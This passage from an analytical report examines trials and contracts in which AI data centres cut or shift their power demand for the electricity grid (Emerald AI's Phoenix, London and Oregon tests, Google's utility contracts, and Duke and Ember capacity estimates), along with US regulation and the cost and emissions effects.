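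*WANSpec* (2026) measured how long Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku took to start answering in different regions of Amazon's cloud. Waiting for a free GPU sometimes added more delay than the network did, so a request could get a faster answer from another continent.

A more serious constraint, noted in *Spatial LLM Workload Shifting Needs Foresight* (2026), is that the second site must already have the right model loaded. Emerald AI ran a single model, which was already loaded at both sites. A cloud company with hundreds of customers would have to decide in advance which models to keep at each site. It would also need spare GPUs at the second site, and keeping them idle for most of the year would be an expensive way to reduce the load on a substation.

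### Chicago and Oregon

Emerald AI's other two American trials have only brief public accounts. In late September and early October 2025, it tested Conductor on 80 H100s in Chicago. The company's slides describe the jobs there as "shielded / unknown", which suggests that Conductor had to manage jobs without knowing what they were. EPRI reports that the cluster responded to requests to cut demand, sustained the cuts and ramped smoothly, but does not give the size or duration of the cuts.

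The latest trial took place in Hillsboro, near Portland, Oregon, and Emerald AI announced the results in March 2026. The cluster had 144 GPUs of the same Blackwell Ultra generation as London's, and the local utility, Portland General Electric, sent the instructions. In its press release, Emerald AI reports four kinds of test:

- a 20% cut during freezing rain, when people use more heating
- cuts of at least 25% for more than six hours on three consecutive days, based on the record heatwave of June 2021
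- a response lasting 24 hours
- changes in load that followed prices in California's electricity market

Emerald AI calls the Oregon trial its largest joint demonstration with NVIDIA, although the Phoenix trial had more GPUs. The company may be right if it is measuring size by power. The Oregon cluster would draw about 195 kW if it used the same power per GPU as the London cluster, which was 1.35 kW including the supporting equipment.

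The 24-hour test, unlike any of the London tests, was long enough for classes C and E of EPRI's Flex MOSAIC framework. But the press release does not give the size of the cut or how much the jobs slowed, and cutting power by 5% for a day would be far easier than cutting it by 25%.

### Trials by other teams

Four of the nine DCFlex demonstrations that EPRI listed in April 2026 do not involve Emerald AI. Google is testing the management of cloud computing jobs in Lenoir, North Carolina, and PADO AI is combining changes in computing and air conditioning in Dallas. The other two concern backup fuel and how a data centre copes with electrical faults. EPRI's list gives no measured results for any of them. Outside DCFlex, OpenAI is testing its own programme to reduce demand at peak hours in Georgia, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand*.

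The most detailed independent measurements come from a much smaller test at EPFL, a Swiss university. *GridPilot* (Constantinescu and Atienza, 2026) reports how quickly three V100 GPUs responded to a signal from the grid. The V100 is older than the A100, and the three GPUs together could draw at most 900 W. The median response took 97 milliseconds, about 400 times faster than the 40 seconds in London, and the slowest of 90 trials took 101 milliseconds.

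GridPilot is this fast because it does almost no computation during an emergency. A small program on a dedicated processor core waits for the signal, looks up the new power cap in a table prepared in advance, and sends it to the GPUs. This takes about 6 milliseconds. The GPUs take most of the remaining time to reduce their power. Slower programs then calculate how to divide the cut among the GPUs. When Constantinescu and Atienza sent the signal through their ordinary control software instead, the slowest 1% of responses took more than 250 milliseconds.

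A GPU can therefore slow down within the one second that Dynamic Containment allows. *PowerSlider* supports this, reporting that it takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to lock a GPU's clock frequency. Most of the 40 seconds in London must have come from something else, perhaps the time Conductor took to choose between jobs and correct its estimates of rack power. Emerald AI has not published a breakdown of the 40 seconds.

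Turning a fast response from three GPUs into a commercial service would take much more work. EPFL triggered the response with a message over a computer network, so the 97 milliseconds do not include the time needed to detect a fall in frequency. A large site would also have to signal thousands of GPUs at once and then keep the cluster's power close to the target. How closely it could do so depends on the jobs. In a separate 30-second test, GridPilot tracked a changing power target with an error of about 2% on steady jobs, but 11% on a job that alternated between computing and idling every few seconds.

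Constantinescu and Atienza also cite a shortfall of 4 to 7 percentage points at the meters of water-cooled sites when the controller does not account for the power that cooling pumps and fans keep drawing. Their correction for this worked in simulations, but they measured only the GPUs.

There is less evidence on continuous adjustment. Emerald AI told the 2025 webinar that Conductor had made a cluster follow a PJM signal that changes every four seconds, but its slides do not state the cluster's size or the tracking error. *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service* (2026) studies a similar task, but only in a simulation of inference on 10,000 H100s.

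### How the trials compare

A dash in the table means the published accounts do not give the information. The power figures for Phoenix and EPFL are the maximum the GPUs could draw.

| Trial | GPUs | Power | Jobs | Notice | Cut and duration | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 A100 | 102 kW (GPUs only) | Training, fine-tuning, inference | Team forecast the peaks | 25% for 3 hours | Emerald AI, from GPU readings |
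| Chicago, autumn 2025 | 80 H100 | – | Unknown to Emerald AI | – | – | – |
| Virginia–Illinois, December 2025 | 160 H100 | 2 × 60 kW | Real-time inference | Planned test | 10% of requests moved, 3 hours | Emerald AI, checked against Oracle's rack data |
| London, December 2025 | 96 Blackwell Ultra | 130 kW | Fine-tuning, batch inference | From none to several minutes | 10–40%, up to 10 hours (10% cut) | Emerald AI, checked against Nebius's rack data |
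| Oregon, announced March 2026 | 144 Blackwell Ultra | – | Chosen by NVIDIA | – | At least 25% for over 6 hours, three days running; 24 hours at unknown depth | – |
| EPFL, 2026 | 3 V100 | 0.9 kW (GPUs only) | Test programs | None | – | The researchers, from GPU readings |

London's clearest advance over Phoenix was that people outside Emerald AI sent instructions without warning, several times in a day. According to Emerald AI's June 2026 slides, the two immediate cuts in that test were 30% and 40%, and took "under 40 seconds and 80 seconds". The white paper gives under 70 seconds for the slower one, so the 40% cut may have taken longer than the "roughly one minute" in the partners' other accounts. Two further cuts of more than 30% followed, each lasting two to three hours.

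Those longer cuts were also deeper than the ones in Phoenix, especially since London's percentages apply to whole racks and not just to GPUs. Steve Smith of National Grid told NVIDIA that London went beyond the American tests by measuring the CPUs and the total power of the computing equipment. That is true of Phoenix, but the Virginia–Illinois team also checked its GPU readings against rack data, in the same month as the London trial.

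In London, Conductor also worked without the advance job profiles that it relied on in Phoenix. It may have done so earlier in the Chicago trial, but without published results nobody can tell how well it handled unfamiliar jobs there.

The Phoenix trial is otherwise better documented than the London one. Colangelo and colleagues list the jobs in each mix, with their tiers and the number of machines they used, so readers can more easily check whether Conductor protected the important jobs.

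None of the published trials reports slowing work for customers who had agreed to it in return for a lower price or an earlier connection. None reports a cut in power use measured at the meter for a whole building, including its cooling. The trials lasted days or weeks, so they cannot show whether a site would still respond reliably after several years of staff changes and software updates.

The trials also did not show what happens when one job fills a data centre. The largest job in Phoenix used 64 GPUs. A company training a leading model may use many thousands of GPUs that must stay synchronised, so slowing a few can delay all the rest. Conductor would have to slow or pause the whole training run, because there would be no lower-priority jobs to slow instead.

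Even the Oregon cluster probably drew only about 0.2 MW. The planned 96 MW Aurora site in Virginia would be nearly 500 times larger.

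## Data centres that cut demand under commercial contracts

Google appears to run the largest commercial programme for slowing data centre computing when the grid is short of power. In March 2026 it announced that its contracts with US utilities covered 1 GW of demand response (lowering or shifting demand at a utility's request). That is about 7,700 times the usual load of the London cluster. But Google has published much less about the cuts it has made than about its commitments.

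### What Google has signed and what it has cut

Google limits or shifts some of its machine-learning work at the request of five utilities, according to *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026). It announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority in August 2025, and has since signed with Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy.

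Terrell, who heads advanced energy at Google, does not say how the gigawatt is divided among the utilities or how fast Google must respond. Some of it would probably come from data centres that are not yet running, because he describes the three newer contracts as a way to connect new sites sooner. Each utility supplies only some of the sites, so none could call on the full gigawatt.

The clearest record of actual cuts comes from Nebraska. Google's *How we're making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* reports that it reduced the power used by machine-learning jobs during three grid events in 2024, in a demonstration with Omaha Public Power District. Latitude Media's *Google expands demand response to target machine learning workloads* describes all three as emergencies. The Omaha demonstration is therefore better evidence than the London trial that an operator will cut its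 load when the grid really needs it, but much weaker evidence of how far or how fast the load can fall, because Google doesn't say how many megawatts it cut or how quickly.

The nearest European case is in Belgium, where Google works with Centrica Energy and the transmission operator Elia. Google delays non-urgent tasks, such as processing YouTube videos, when demand is highest. It has a similar arrangement in Taiwan. It gives no figures for either. Google also warns that flexibility will be available only at certain sites, because Search, Maps and cloud customers in fields such as healthcare need high reliability.

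New Project Media's *Google to provide demand response services on machine learning* reports that Google agreed to move non-urgent computing at its data centre in Fort Wayne, Indiana, away from peak periods. The utility credits Google's bill according to how much Google actually cuts demand, and Google must repay part of the annual credit if it falls short. PJM, the regional grid operator, requires the utility to secure enough generating capacity for its customers' peak demand, so a lower peak saves the utility money.

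Indiana's regulators had not yet approved the agreement when New Project Media described it, and the utility had redacted key details from its testimony, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the commitment is.

### Batteries, generators and other people's demand

A data centre can draw less power from the grid by slowing its GPUs or by running them at full speed on another source of power. The utility's meter records the same drop in either case. Canary Media describes a deal that Microsoft made in 2016 for a data centre in Cheyenne, Wyoming. The deal relied on gas-fired backup generators, so it is not evidence that AI jobs can slow down.

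| Method | Effect on the site's computing | What limits how long it lasts | Does it relieve the site's own substation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing or pausing jobs | Work finishes later | How long the jobs' owners will wait | Yes |
| Batteries | None | Stored energy | Yes |
| On-site generators | None | Fuel and pollution limits | Yes |
| Paying other customers to cut | None | Those customers' terms | Only if they draw power through it |

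Google also uses the last method. In June 2026 it agreed to fund a 100 MW "virtual power plant", a scheme that pays many other customers in the PJM region to shift their electricity use together. Lutz (2026) reported in *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant in PJM* that, according to Google's head of data-centre energy, this is often faster and cheaper than using the flexibility of Google's own sites. The scheme had grown to more than 1 GW by October, Howland (2026) reported in *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*.

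That gigawatt is separate from the one in Google's own contracts. The scheme also suggests that slowing AI jobs is expensive, since a company that knows how to do it often prefers to pay someone else to cut demand.

### Aurora and Santa Clara

The largest project meant to follow the trials is late. Digital Realty, which leases data-centre space to other companies, is building the 96 MW Aurora site in Manassas, Virginia, with technology from NVIDIA and Emerald AI. In October 2025, S&P Global (2025) reported that the site would open in the first half of 2026. By March, Fortune (2026) was reporting that it would open later in the year, once a series of pilots had succeeded. On 16 September, Sivaram (2026) still wrote in *Data centers can be good citizens* that the partners would turn it on "later this year", and they do not appear to have announced an opening since.

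Aurora will also be an NVIDIA research centre. If NVIDIA's own staff run most of the jobs, the site could test the engineering at full scale without showing whether paying customers will accept delays.

Silicon Valley Power, the city's electricity company in Santa Clara, California, is closer to using flexibility to decide who gets connected. It has good reason to try, since data centres use 60% of its electricity (The Silicon Valley Voice, *At SVP, AI Drives Electricity Demand*). *AI Energy Impacts* (Procos, 2026) lists 58 data centres in the company's 19.3-square-mile service area, which has a peak demand of 746 MW.

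Silicon Valley Power and Emerald AI announced a pilot at an NVIDIA data centre in April 2026 (City of Santa Clara, *Silicon Valley Power and Emerald AI Launch Pilot*, 2026). Construction Dive reported in June that Emerald AI was developing a two-way link through which the utility could monitor the site's load, send a signal and see the load fall. The first phase uses simulated events, such as a forecast heatwave or a sudden lightning strike, so it is closer to the London trial than to Google's contracts.

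By August the utility had also set up a Flexible Load Interconnection Program, which offers faster and larger connections to data centres that commit to verified cuts in demand. SiliconANGLE reported this along with a commercial deployment in California, where a data centre "flexed its entire load" during peak demand. This could mean that the site stopped drawing grid power, or that the software controlled every job but reduced the total load only partly. The claim is hard to assess without knowing how many megawatts the site cut, for how long, and whether batteries helped.

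### What changes at 96 megawatts

A 40% cut at Aurora would reduce demand on the grid by 38 MW, compared with 52 kW in London. Some of the differences between the two sites can be estimated with the earlier assumptions for London.

Cooling affects how much the racks must cut, because a utility counts the load of the whole site. If cooling took 20% of Aurora's 96 MW and did not respond during a short event, the racks would have to cut their 77 MW by half, or 38 MW, to lower the site's load by 40%.

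At 1.35 kW per GPU, as in London, 77 MW would power about 57,000 GPUs. Aurora will use NVIDIA's newer Rubin generation, so its GPU count will differ, but Conductor would still have to send commands to tens of thousands of chips and check their response. The speed of the cut also starts to matter to the grid. A fall of 38 MW in 40 seconds is nearly 1 MW per second, and demand would rise just as fast if all the GPUs returned to full power at once.

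Cutting demand may be hardest at sites with tenants, because the landlord may hold the grid connection while the tenants decide which jobs to run. Suppose two tenants each use half of a site's power, and one runs only a live chatbot service and refuses any slowdown. The other would have to cut its own load by 80% to cut the site's load by 40%. Under the London assumptions, pausing all its jobs would cut its load by only about 62%, because idle GPUs and the equipment around them keep drawing power. The landlord would need batteries, generators or a different lease.

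Developers do not yet know what power cuts tenants will accept. TeraWulf is building a 750 MW data centre called Mariner Lake for two anchor tenants, and its executive James Kacergis told the trade press that the depth and length of cuts that would attract customers are "not yet clear". A project at the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) may help answer this, since Emerald AI's software will handle a wider mix of scientific and AI research jobs there than it did in London.

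Large sites will probably combine software with batteries. *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint* (Vincent, 2026) describes NVIDIA's new technical requirements for battery storage and liquid cooling. NVIDIA also offers software, DSX Flex, that manages a site's grid power, batteries and generators together. A large cut in grid demand at such a site would be useful to the grid, but readers could no longer tell from it how much the computing had slowed unless the operator published that figure too.

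### The US rules behind the contracts

US regulators are giving data centres a reason to sign these contracts by creating ways for customers that can cut their load to connect earlier. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, ordered PJM to create new transmission services for large customers that share a site with a power station. One is an interim non-firm service for customers waiting for network upgrades. Another lets a customer reserve a fixed amount of grid power and rely on the power station for the rest.

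FERC went further on 18 June 2026, when it issued orders to all six regional grid operators it oversees. The orders gave each operator 60 days to justify its existing rules or rewrite them, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The fastest way to connect a data centre* (2026). Harder (2026), in *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*, reports that the operators must examine new options. Given the choice the orders allowed, this seems more accurate than Sivaram's statement that FERC directed them to "make room" for flexible customers.

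Texas's grid operator was finalising rules in September to let controllable data centres connect sooner. Muthiah and Parmar (2026) argue in *How load flexibility buys time for America's data center boom* that where power is scarce, new customers increasingly have to bring either their own supply or some flexibility in their demand.

### Emerald AI's investors and the new alliance

Investors expect a large market. In March 2026, Fortune put Emerald AI's total funding at $68 million. The $150 million round in August, at a valuation of $1.05 billion, raised the total to more than $220 million. Dina reports that Energize Capital and DCVC led the round, and that Siemens, GE Vernova, the German power producer RWE and the CIA-backed fund In-Q-Tel also took part. Twelve of the world's 500 largest companies by revenue now hold stakes in Emerald AI and sit on its advisory board.

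On 16 September, Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA launched the AI Energy Management Alliance to press for favourable rules. Its members include the AI company Anthropic, National Grid, and the power producers AES, Constellation, NRG and RWE. Sivaram counts 18 members, while Harder counts 20 companies and organisations. The alliance is technically a relaunch of a largely inactive group founded in 2014 to represent demand-response companies.

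Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, sets out its principles:

- A data centre should agree before it connects how it will behave during brief disturbances, requests to cut its load and emergencies.
- The industry should use the same technical requirements and performance measures.
- Customers that make credible, verifiable commitments should connect faster.
- Connection charges should reflect a customer's actual effect on the grid, including any upgrades it makes unnecessary.

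The alliance accepts cuts from software, batteries or generators. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, Google and Emerald AI launch flexible data center consortium*, reports that the alliance's first priority is best practices that developers can adopt before they switch on new sites. Sivaram accepts that only "verifiable and enforceable" flexibility should earn a better connection. But NVIDIA, National Grid and RWE all hold stakes in Emerald AI, so others will have to judge whether the alliance's standards are strict enough.

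Critics focus on who pays. On its company blog, a weak source, Nexithon Technologies calls the alliance's claim of 100 GW of new capacity a slogan and argues that the real dispute is over costs. Two weeks before the launch, Jacobs (2026), an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, complained in *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not* that utilities and data-centre companies had repeatedly passed up chances to protect consumers. Jacobs was writing about the industry's promises in general, but the complaint is relevant to the alliance's last principle. If a developer pays less because its flexibility avoids an upgrade, and the site then fails to cut its load, other customers are left without the upgrade or the money for it.

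*Data centers don't need special treatment to get power faster* (Madaeni, 2026) makes a milder objection. Madaeni, chief executive of the company Verse, would give a clearer path to any project whose demand is predictable, controllable and financially secure. The alliance could probably accept most of that.

Google's contracts have weakened an older criticism, that commercial operators will not slow their computers at all. Sharma Frank, an adviser to Emerald AI, quotes the data-centre specialist David Mytton calling the idea that they would "completely disconnected from commercial realities". But Google also spends money on other customers' flexibility, which suggests that Mytton was partly right about the economics.

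### What utilities still ask for

Utilities want to know that a data centre will cut its demand. Chris Karwick, Silicon Valley Power's chief operating officer, told reporters that the utility must have complete control of the circuit breaker that supplies a flexible data centre. He called this "non-negotiable" for a site that wants a faster connection and more capacity. The utility could then disconnect the site itself if the software failed.

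Anuja Ratnayake, who leads EPRI's DCFlex programme, said data centres resist being disconnected by a breaker because they would lose control of expensive, sensitive hardware that needs a more gradual reduction in power. Disconnecting a very large customer can also harm the grid, which would have to cope with the sudden loss of as much as a gigawatt of demand. But utilities have learned from earlier programmes that they cannot always depend on voluntary cuts.

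Emerald AI proposes that the utility and the data centre set limits in advance. The utility would set the largest cut, the shortest notice, and the number and length of events, while the data centre would set "hard floors" to protect critical jobs. Emerald AI's head of product, Mansi Shah, says these floors would hold "under all circumstances". They could not hold if Silicon Valley Power disconnected a site by opening its breaker, so a data centre there would still need backup power for its critical jobs.

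Portland General Electric, which sent the instructions in the Oregon trial, wants to see a data centre's load and be able to dispatch it. Isaac Barrow, its senior manager for data centres, doubts that ordinary bill credits are large enough to make AI companies slow profitable work. He expects an earlier grid connection to be a stronger incentive. That may be true when the developer signs, but the utility also needs a penalty that still matters years later, once the data centre is connected.

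Utilities and data centres also lack a standard contract and a common way to exchange signals. A company with sites in several states may face a different system at each utility. Joe Reele of the equipment maker Schneider Electric says a single system is difficult to agree on because there are 50 state jurisdictions and many proprietary platforms. In April 2026, EPRI signed a memorandum of understanding with the Open Compute Project Foundation, which develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, to work on common standards and protocols.

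## What modelling says about the capacity flexibility could free

In its press release, National Grid extrapolates from the London trial to the whole UK. It expects the country to have more than 6 GW of data centres by 2030, and suggests that AI data centres could then give more than 2 GW back to the grid when needed. The deepest power cut in the trial was 52 kW, so freeing 2 GW would take about 38,000 clusters like London's, all making their deepest cut at once.

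### The arithmetic behind the 2 GW claim

The press release does not show how National Grid reached 2 GW, but the figure is consistent with the trial. It is a third of 6 GW, and a cut of one third falls between the 30% and 40% emergency cuts in London. With a 40% cut, 5 GW of running load would be enough to free 2 GW.

However, data centres rarely draw all the power they could. *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (Knittel, Senga and Wang, 2025) cites a typical figure of around 80% of capacity. At that rate, 6 GW of data centres would draw 4.8 GW. The table shows how the result changes with how much load takes part and how deep the cut is.

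| Data centres taking part | Running load | Cut | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, at full power | 6 GW | 33% | 2.0 GW |
| All, at 80% of capacity | 4.8 GW | 40% | 1.9 GW |
| All, at 80% of capacity | 4.8 GW | 30% | 1.4 GW |
| Half, at 80% of capacity | 2.4 GW | 40% | 1.0 GW |
| All, at 80% of capacity, for ten hours | 4.8 GW | 10% | 0.5 GW |

The last row uses the only depth that the London partners published for a ten-hour cut.

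To reach 2 GW, nearly every data centre in the country would have to be running, have suitable software and have enough work that could wait. National Grid's 6 GW covers data centres of all kinds, but the trial tested one AI cluster that mostly ran fine-tuning jobs. The trial's percentage cuts applied only to rack power. If cooling uses 20% of the load, as assumed earlier, a 40% cut in rack power would free about 1.5 GW from 4.8 GW of running load.

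The phrase "add capacity back" here means that the data centres would add 4 GW to peak demand instead of 6 GW. They would not supply any power, and the country would still need more generation and network capacity than it would without them.

Offsetting the 1 GW half-time surge that the trial recreated would take a 30% cut from data centres drawing 3.3 GW. If they were running at 80% of capacity, that would require about 4.2 GW of data centres, or 70% of the 2030 total. Offsetting the 1.6 GW surge after the final whistle would take the same percentage cut from data centres drawing 5.3 GW, which is more than all the sites together would be drawing.

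### How much new load could fit under past peaks

*Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), estimates how much new load the existing US power system could serve if that load drew less power at the busiest times. The often-repeated figure of about 100 GW comes from this study.

They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the organisations that match supply and demand in each region. Together these cover 95% of the country's summer peak. For each region, the researchers found the highest summer and winter demand in those nine years and treated it as the most the system could serve in that season. They then added the same amount of new load to every hour. Whenever the total went over the limit, the new load had to fall by the excess:

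Cut in an hour = existing demand + new load − past peak (or zero if the result is negative)

In an invented region with a past peak of 50 GW, a new load of 5 GW would have to respond as follows.

| Existing demand | Total with new load | Cut needed | Share of new load cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GW | 55 GW | 5 GW | 100% |
| 48 GW | 53 GW | 3 GW | 60% |
| 46 GW | 51 GW | 1 GW | 20% |
| 45 GW or less | 50 GW or less | None | 0% |

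Norris and colleagues defined the curtailment rate as the energy cut over a year divided by the energy the new load would use if it ran at full power all year. For each region, they searched for the size of new load that would produce a chosen rate, averaged over the nine years. The table shows new load as a national total and the other two columns as averages across regions.

| Curtailment rate | New load that would fit | Hours with a cut each year | Average length of a cut |
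|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

A curtailment rate of 0.5% is equivalent to shutting down the new load completely for 44 hours a year. Most cuts are partial, so they spread over 177 hours and average about a quarter of the new load. Some customers already accept that many hours through programmes at two Californian utilities, which allow up to 180 hours of interruptions a year.

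There is so much room for new load because average demand in the 22 regions was only 53% of peak demand. Regions with steadier demand in their busiest season generally had less room.

The spare capacity also runs out quickly. Roughly doubling the new load, from 98 GW to 215 GW, multiplies the hours of cuts by ten. Evolved Energy Research, an energy modelling firm, also finds diminishing returns, because costs rise as more flexible data centres connect and have to use more expensive generation to stay under the existing peak.

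### Would a 40% cut be enough?

The London cluster could have made most of these cuts, but not the deepest ones. At the 0.5% rate, the new load would have to cut no more than a quarter of its power in 106 of the 177 hours, and no more than half in 155. The other 22 hours would need deeper cuts. A data centre that could shed no more than 40% would therefore fall short in between 22 and 71 hours of an average year.

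Those are also the hours that matter most to a planner. The new load must fall to zero in the hour that set the past peak, as the first row of the invented example shows. PJM, the largest of the 22 regions, could take 17.8 GW of new load at the 0.5% rate. If that load could fall by only 40%, 10.7 GW would still be running in the peak hour, and total demand would exceed the record by that amount.

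Norris and colleagues avoid this problem by counting any way of drawing less from the grid, whether a site slows its computers, sends work elsewhere or starts its own generators. Their 98 GW is therefore an estimate of how much load the system could take if the sites could stop drawing power from the grid when asked. It does not measure how far software alone could reduce their load.

### What the Duke estimate leaves out

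Norris and colleagues treat each region as if power could flow freely within it, but a new data centre might keep regional demand below its past peak and still overload the transformer or line that feeds it. They acknowledge this and warn that their results are not an accurate estimate of the load the system could add. An accurate estimate would require simulating the flow of power through the network with each new site in place.

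This omission matters for connections because a region with 10 GW of headroom could have none in the district where developers want to build.

The method also leaves out how quickly power stations can start and change their output, and it assumes that the system is under most strain when demand is highest. As wind and solar grow, the strain may instead be greatest when demand is fairly high and they produce little power.

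Some of the simplifications make the estimate of freed capacity too low. Grid operators keep more generation available than the highest demand on record, so demand slightly above that record would not necessarily cause a shortage. The researchers also assumed that the new load would run at full power around the clock, but a site that usually drew 80% of its capacity would need smaller cuts.

### Why Ember finds so little load to shift

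Ember, an energy think tank in London, is far less optimistic. In *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention but only 3% of global capacity*, published in October 2026, it estimates that only about 3% of the world's data-centre capacity will be able to shift its load by 2030. In seven of the nine markets it examined, load shifting could lower peak demand by less than 0.6%.

Ember bases its estimate on how data centres are used. It expects about 87% of capacity in 2030 to run cloud services, company IT systems and AI inference, which have to respond to users immediately. Sites that train AI models are more flexible but make up the other 13%, according to EcoPortal's *La autogeneración de energía en centros de datos reducirá un 2 %* (2026). If the whole 3% comes from training sites, Ember is assuming that they can shift a little under a quarter of their capacity.

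The result depends heavily on how Ember sorts the work. Ember acknowledges in *Data centres for grids* that data are limited and that it uses assumptions from other literature. Some of the work in the 87% can be delayed, such as Google's video processing and London's batch inference, and even the live inference in Virginia slowed only slightly under power caps. The 3% therefore probably underestimates what is technically possible, though nobody has shown that ordinary cloud sites can match London's 40%.

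Ember sees more potential in on-site generators and batteries, because they can relieve the grid even when little of a site's work can be delayed. EcoPortal describes Ember's example of two large sites in Texas, Stargate Abilene and Comanche Circle, which have a planned total of 5.6 GW.

| Method | Relief to the grid | Share of the sites' capacity | Share of Texas's projected 2030 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
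| Shifting load | 0.55 GW | 10% | 0.4% |
| Switching to on-site generation | 2.7 GW | 48% | 2% |

On-site power gives nearly five times as much relief. The 2% in EcoPortal's headline is the effect of these two sites on the Texas grid, not a global forecast. Load shifting also does better at these sites than in Ember's global average, which includes many ordinary cloud data centres.

Storage may become more common for reasons largely unrelated to peak demand on the grid. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that the load of AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. Operators need batteries to smooth those swings, and could also use them to draw less from the grid when it is short of power.

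The larger drawback of generators is the emissions they could add. Developers have announced 40 GW of on-site generation for data centres in Texas, according to EcoPortal's *Ember señala que solo el 3 % de la capacidad* (2026), and Ember warns that much of this type of capacity could burn fossil fuels. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) estimates that building and running all the gas plants announced at US data centres would add emissions equal to 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total. Many of those plants are meant to supply a site only until it gets a grid connection, but BloombergNEF expects that some may be profitable enough to keep running afterwards.

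A generator that runs for 100 hours a year, to cover the grid's worst peaks, emits about 1% as much as the same machine running all year. The risk is that a developer builds a plant for the peaks, or for a few years' wait, and then ends up running it all the time.

Location matters too. MIT CPC's policy brief *Data Centers and the Grid* (2026) points out that if a data centre pays for generation elsewhere, the network still has to carry the power to the site.

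### Why 98 gigawatts and 3% can both be right

The American and global figures measure different things, so a reader cannot set one against the other directly.

| Estimate | Starting assumption | Result | Includes on-site power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Grid, 2 GW | AI data centres respond much as the London cluster did | Size of the cut | No |
| Norris and colleagues, 98 GW | New load falls as far as necessary | Amount of new load that would fit | Yes |
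| Ember, 3% | Only some types of work can wait | Share of capacity that could shift its load | No, Ember counts it separately |

The 98 GW is the amount of new demand that Norris and colleagues calculate by assuming a level of flexibility, while the 3% is Ember's estimate of how much of a given demand could move. A data centre that runs only live chatbots but has enough batteries and generators to leave the grid for three hours could count in full towards the 98 GW and not at all towards the 3%, because it would meet the condition set by Norris and colleagues without shifting any work.

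If Ember is roughly right, most of the 98 GW would depend on batteries and generators. Software could still make the smaller cuts, which are the most common, and reduce the backup power a site needs for the larger ones. Ember also concludes that the two methods work best together.

National Grid's claim is more like Ember's, since both are about the size of a cut in existing load. National Grid's cut of 2 GW from 6 GW is 33%, eleven times Ember's global average.

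### What the estimates suggest for Britain

Applying Ember's 3% to Britain would give only 0.18 GW from 6 GW of data centres. This estimate is crude because Britain's mix of sites may differ from the world's. The UK is one of the nine markets Ember examined. If it is also one of the seven where load shifting would lower the peak by less than 0.6%, the saving would be under 0.3 GW on a peak like last winter's 47.3 GW. National Grid's 2 GW would be 4.2% of that peak.

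The Duke method, which estimates how much room a grid has outside its busiest hours, gives a much more encouraging result. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius write that without upgrades, the British grid lacks room for gigawatt-scale AI sites in its busiest hours. A Duke-style study of Britain would show how much room there is at other times. The 98 GW in the United States equals 13% of the regions' combined summer peak. The same share of Britain's winter peak is about 6 GW, which is coincidentally close to the amount National Grid expects by 2030.

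That estimate is too rough to use for planning a connection. A proper one would need Britain's own hourly demand figures, because headroom depends on how demand varies through the year. It would also have to subtract wind and solar output from demand, because Britain is most likely to run short of power on cold, still days. The average American cut at the 0.5% rate lasted about two hours, but a calm spell can last for days. Network capacity is also hard to find in London, even when the country has spare generation.

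European modelling offers a closer comparison than the American study. The German think tank Agora Energiewende examined a rule that would require data centres to be flexible for 1.5% of the hours in a year, affecting 0.6% of their electricity use. By 2035 the rule would make 4 GW of fossil-fuel and other thermal power stations unnecessary and save €500 million a year.

The cuts would average 40% of the data centres' load (0.6% divided by 1.5%), which matches the deepest cut in London. The rule would apply for about 130 hours a year. A cluster like London's could meet it fairly easily, but it would be hard for the cloud and inference sites that Ember considers inflexible, unless they have their own power supply.

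The Renewable Energy Association (REA, 2026), a British trade body, argues that the technology for flexible data centres already exists but that a policy to reward it is missing. The estimates suggest that information about the sites is missing too. Depending on the method and on whether batteries and generators count, 6 GW of British data centres might offer anything from under 0.2 GW to more than 2 GW of flexibility. Only a survey of what the sites run and what backup they have could narrow that range.

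### Lower costs, and sometimes higher emissions

Even a little flexibility can save money, because the power system needs fewer power stations that run for only a few hours a year. Knittel and colleagues estimated the savings for three American regions that will have 82% of the country's data-centre demand in 2030. They used GenX, a model that finds the cheapest combination of power stations to build, close and run over a representative year.

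The researchers modelled delayed computing as a backlog:

Backlog now = backlog an hour ago − delayed work done this hour + work newly delayed

In the modelling, up to a fifth of the load could move, within a window of between one and 24 hours. A negative backlog means the data centre has done some work early. Delayed work had to fit into the 20% of capacity that data centres normally leave unused. The London cluster had much less spare capacity.

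In every case, the system cost less with flexible data centres than with data centres that had a constant load. The effect on carbon dioxide emissions depended on the region.

| Region | Wind and solar share of generation | Largest cost saving | Effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 54% | 5% | Down by as much as 40% |
| Western states | 33% | 2% | Up in some cases, by no more than 3% |
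| Mid-Atlantic | 22% | 4% | Up in some cases, by no more than 3% |

Moving work to cheaper hours makes wind and solar farms more valuable by using their power when it is plentiful. It also makes demand steadier, which suits coal plants that are expensive to turn up and down. In the model, the first effect was stronger in Texas, where more wind farms opened and more coal plants closed. In the Mid-Atlantic, coal often supplied the power in cheap hours. More coal plants closed there too, but the remaining ones ran harder, and their average output rose from 50% to 59% of capacity.

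To check the explanation, Knittel and colleagues made wind and solar 30% more expensive in the Texas model. The share of generation from wind and solar fell to 21%, the coal plants stayed open, and flexibility now raised emissions by up to 5%.

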